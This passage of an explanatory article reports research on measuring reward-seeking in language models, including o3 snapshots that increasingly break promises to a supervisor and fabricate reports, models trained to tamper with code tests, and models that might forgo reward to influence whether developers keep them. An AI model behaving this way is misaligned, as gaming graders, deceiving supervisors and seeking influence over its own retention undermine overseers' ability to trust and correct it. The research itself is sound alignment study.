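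where R is the share of answers with style f. If 70% of answers use f in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed only the users would have a negative gap. The researchers mostly chose styles with no right answer, for example single or double quotation marks, and also compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with invented EU laws.

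The documents need to describe two parties whose preferences conflict. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that others shared it. For example, a model that learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks may use them because it assumes users like them too.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right party every time on short Python tasks. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. They also acknowledge that differences between the documents could bias the comparison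 towards one party. Changes between versions of a model are therefore more trustworthy than the size of any single gap.

### Reward-seeking over a training run

In the main experiment, the researchers applied the test to four snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken during reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late snapshot. The gaps between other parties changed comparatively little, so later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets.

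Coding style does no harm either way, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. One collection of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. This is how often the model broke its promise, from about 300 attempts per condition:

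| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column is the odds of a broken promise in one condition divided by the odds in the other. For the late snapshot, the odds are 87 to 13 and 9 to 91, a ratio of about 68. In another test, where the model could fabricate a report to avoid bad consequences, the late snapshot again responded far more strongly than the early one to what it believed the grader rewarded.

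The late snapshot broke its promise at close to the same 87% rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finished tasks therefore hardly changed its behaviour, while learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise nine times out of ten. The model may already have assumed that graders reward finished tasks. Both collections of documents reduced how often the early snapshot broke its promise to well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that any document about promises and honesty makes a model somewhat more honest.

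This is the most direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but it comes from a single training run of an older model. The test also requires training the model on documents, which might alter more than the intended beliefs. The researchers considered other explanations for the rise, including that later snapshots absorb the documents better or reason for longer, and found none that accounted for it. They did not broadly compare the models' behaviour on unrelated tasks before and after this training.

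The test also gave the expected result on models that other people had trained. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned through reinforcement learning to tamper with the tests for their code. The documents never mentioned this trick. The table shows the average gap in the grader's favour for one coding style on short Python tasks:

| Model | Before training on reward hacking | After |
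|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

So learning to cheat on tests made both models more responsive to the coding style the grader supposedly preferred, even though that style has nothing to do with cheating. Learning a set of narrow tricks would not explain this. The much smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected it less deeply. But the test may also have suited Kimi K2.5 less well, because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and Kimi K2.5 comes from another company.

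### What models reason about, openly and otherwise

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can show their aims more directly. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 snapshots reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. They took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so reading the reasoning alone would have missed some of these cases.

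Researchers can also look inside the network. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, a later model, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell, so the representation had helped the model earn reward. A model could use such a representation because it pursues reward, or because the grader's standards help it to understand an unclear task.

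A model that pursues reward may also misjudge what earns it. In an example from OpenAI, a model taking a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions could correctly recognise that the test was about alignment and still conclude that obeying would earn the reward. Its pursuit of reward would then cause its low score. In some scenarios late in the o3 training run, the model's reasoning about tests and training had become so elaborate that researchers found it hard to tell whether it believed it was in training. Both problems limit what researchers can infer from a low score or from a model's apparent failure to pursue reward.

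### Motives that fit the same behaviour

The belief test measures whether a model follows what it thinks the grader rewards, but not why. Its designers distinguish *terminal* reward-seeking, where the model pursues approval or reward as an end in itself, from *instrumental* reward-seeking, where it does so to serve another goal, such as avoiding modification. Both kinds of model adapt to a grader while one is present, and the designers deliberately include both in their definition of reward-seeking.

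Redwood Research divides the possibilities further. All of these motives could earn a high return in training:

| What the agent pursues | Where it would part from an agent that seeks reward for the whole episode |
|---|---|
| The reward credited to its current action | Where the training rules credit single actions differently from the episode |
| Influence over how the AI behaves once in use | Where giving up some reward makes developers more likely to keep it |
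| A long-term goal that such influence would serve | Where reward no longer helps with that goal |
| Many narrower aims that together score well | In situations where those aims no longer lead to reward |

Discounting can make maximising the return from each action differ from maximising the total reward for an episode. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 3 now or 5 at the next step, with γ = 0.5. The later reward counts for only 2.5, so taking 3 now has the higher return. An agent that wanted the largest total for the episode would wait. Language models often get one undiscounted reward at the end of an answer. The two aims then lead to the same choices, so more training of that kind cannot distinguish between them.

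Redwood considers an agent more likely to aim for something such as reward than to pursue reward as a means to a long-term goal, other things being equal, because the long-term goal requires an extra step of reasoning that doesn't help during training. This argument from simplicity is plausible but not based on measurement, and Redwood stresses that it is far from certain that any of these single-minded motives will arise.

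An *honest test* can tell some of them apart. The developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training inside an isolated computer system, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept, even if it expects the developers to retire it afterwards. A model that wants lasting influence or pursues the task should decline.

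The offer works only if the model believes it, and a model may reasonably suspect that the developers will train against whatever it does. If they train against models that accept, a reward-seeking model may learn only to distrust such offers. The training could also favour models that seek influence, since those models would pass the test from the start.
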